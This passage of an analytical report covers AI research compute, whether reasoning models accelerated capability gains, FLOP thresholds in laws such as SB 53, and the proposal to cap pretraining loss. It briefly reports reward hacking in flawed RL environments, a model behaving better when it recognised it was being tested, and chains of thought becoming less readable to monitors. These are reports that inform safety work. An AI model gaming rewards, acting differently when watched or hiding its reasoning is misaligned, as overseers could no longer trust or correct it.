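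A month later, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 open problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). The company posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems, about 9% of the total, and withdrew three over a sign error. A single prompt may still require a lot of computation, because the model can reason for a long time before it answers. OpenAI has not said how many tokens each problem took.

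Trying one prompt on each of many problems finds the ones the model can already solve, and most failures use little compute. Using thousands of agents makes sense for a single problem whose solution would be very valuable, provided that something can check their work. Both efforts needed a model that could make progress on research problems. The results don't show how the two methods compare on the same problem, because OpenAI has not reported what a single prompt achieved on Navier–Stokes or what thousands of agents would add on the other problems.

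### How laboratories divide their compute

Leading laboratories use most of their compute for work other than the final training of the models they sell. In *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025), Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference. Final training runs made up a minority of the $5 billion. These are outside estimates, and no leading laboratory publishes a full breakdown of its compute across pretraining, RL, experiments and serving customers.

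In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief architect, said that most Claude models released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Those below that figure included models that were the most capable available. 10²⁶ FLOP is about 15 times the training compute of Apertus 70B. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish a run of that size in 29 days.

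Kaplan explains that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in ability, so a model's loss is now a better guide to its ability than the compute used in a single training run. He still considers compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, for generating training text and for RL. This complicates any comparison between the two routes, because a better algorithm may reduce the compute needed to train the next model only after thousands of experiments that the model's FLOP count leaves out. Counting only the final training run therefore understates the compute used by the laboratory that did the research, though not by one that copies the method.

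### Whether progress has accelerated

Forecasters have mostly looked at the combined effect of all these changes. Since OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score on Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year, whereas the best score among models without long reasoning had been rising by 6. The best score also jumped at the start. In December 2024, o1 scored 142.7, while the best model without long reasoning scored 135.2. Models improving by 6 points a year would have taken 15 months to close that gap.

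In its April 2026 report, Epoch AI tested whether the change was more than noise. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each one predicted later scores. For the capability index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics, the best predictions overall came from two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. A fourth index, based on WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML is a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

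Epoch AI gives two reasons for caution about what caused the acceleration. RL, test-time compute and written reasoning all grew within the same few months, so the trend doesn't show which of them was responsible. The three indexes that sped up are also weighted towards mathematics and programming, where programs can check answers and RL works best. The dates don't match exactly either. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI put the change in the capability index in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and a similar change in METR's time horizons in October.

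The gap between 14 and 6 points a year does not isolate what RL and longer reasoning add to a fixed base model. Epoch AI's line for models without long reasoning ends with GPT-4.5 in early 2025, when labs were turning their attention elsewhere. The line for reasoning models runs into 2026 and includes gains from better pretraining.

In a late 2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* on LessWrong, nostalgebraist proposes using the timing of each laboratory's acceleration to test its cause. The comment observes that only OpenAI's progress accelerated in 2024. Anthropic's did so in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Many people credited Anthropic's acceleration to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that large-scale RL for reasoning caused it, with the effect reaching Anthropic a year later than OpenAI.

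Epoch AI's scores fit the description. Anthropic's best score rose by about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, and by about 22 points a year from then to Fable 5. But Anthropic's pretraining loss also fell, from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.250 by the spring of 2026. Better pretraining could therefore explain some of Anthropic's acceleration. It is a weaker explanation for OpenAI's acceleration in 2024, when the loss hardly changed.

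### Legal thresholds in training compute

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need safety measures. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both set the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ FLOP. In early 2025, Caputo warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that such laws assumed AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at test time.

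McCandlish's disclosure illustrates the problem, since most of the 2026 Claude models fall below the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold. Kaplan expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without exceeding it in a single run. California's law counts the compute used for RL and other later training, so developers can't avoid the threshold by shifting compute from pretraining to RL. The law doesn't count compute used for experiments, and no training threshold can account for the compute a customer adds at test time.

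Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, which would cover more models for a while. If training becomes three to four times as efficient each year, as the estimates in earlier sections suggest, a developer can match today's 10²⁶ FLOP model with 10²⁵ FLOP in about two years. A fixed threshold would then need lowering again, and each reduction would bring in more small developers whose models are far from the frontier.

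### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki proposes that laboratories agree on limits based on loss and other measurements, and commit not to cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss would account for better algorithms and data, which a limit on FLOP misses. Compared with benchmarks, loss saturates more slowly, may give warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and can be measured before RL starts.

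Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but has three objections to using it as a limit. The first is that, by his figures, a limit between 0.88 and 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Pachocki had already listed progress outside pretraining among the difficulties with such a limit, along with comparing losses between companies.

The second objection, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) also reports, is that a developer could make its pretraining loss look worse with almost no downside. It could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, add a second training objective, or let the test text's format drift from the training text's. These changes wouldn't necessarily weaken the model after RL, and customers don't pay for a low pretraining loss, as 机器之心 notes in its account of the post. By contrast, a company that made its finished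 model score worse on a capability index would usually have to sell a worse product or lie about the results.

Kaplan's third objection is that a cap would push laboratories to put more effort into RL. They could train a smaller base model much harder with RL, or move ordinary next-token prediction into the RL stage, where it wouldn't count towards the cap. He considers intensive RL the riskier route. Anthropic uses thousands of RL environments, the simulated tasks on which a model practises, and a badly designed reward in even one can teach a model to pursue high scores rather than do the task as intended. Anthropic has evidence that flawed environments contributed to some recent incidents.

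As further evidence, Kaplan cites an automated audit of four Claude models that went through later training at about the same time. A higher score means more misaligned behaviour, or behaviour that departs from what people intended. The scores fell as the base model got larger and more capable, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better.

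A serious counterargument is that a better base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI found that its models can do more tasks without a chain of thought as loss falls, and it reported that GPT-6 Astra's chains of thought had become somewhat less readable. Kaplan accepts the concern but replies that the models used as monitors will improve too.

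The earlier evidence on RL makes a complete switch to it less likely than Kaplan's argument might suggest. In Shen and colleagues' chess experiments, models with lower pretraining loss gained more from the same RL, so a cap on loss would also reduce the gains from the RL that replaced pretraining. RL would still bring some gains, as the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 shows. Laboratories could also use the delay to look for better methods, a risk that Lorica takes from Anthropic's reply.

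Larsen and colleagues think a limit on loss is worthwhile but weaker than other proposals for slowing AI development, and would use it as one part of a larger scheme. Kaplan would also keep loss as an early warning, and would add the finished model's score on a capability index, tests of its ability to evade monitoring, and measurements of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Laboratories would have to agree on a test-time budget for the capability index to work as a limit, because a model that stays under the limit with one attempt might exceed it with a thousand agents.
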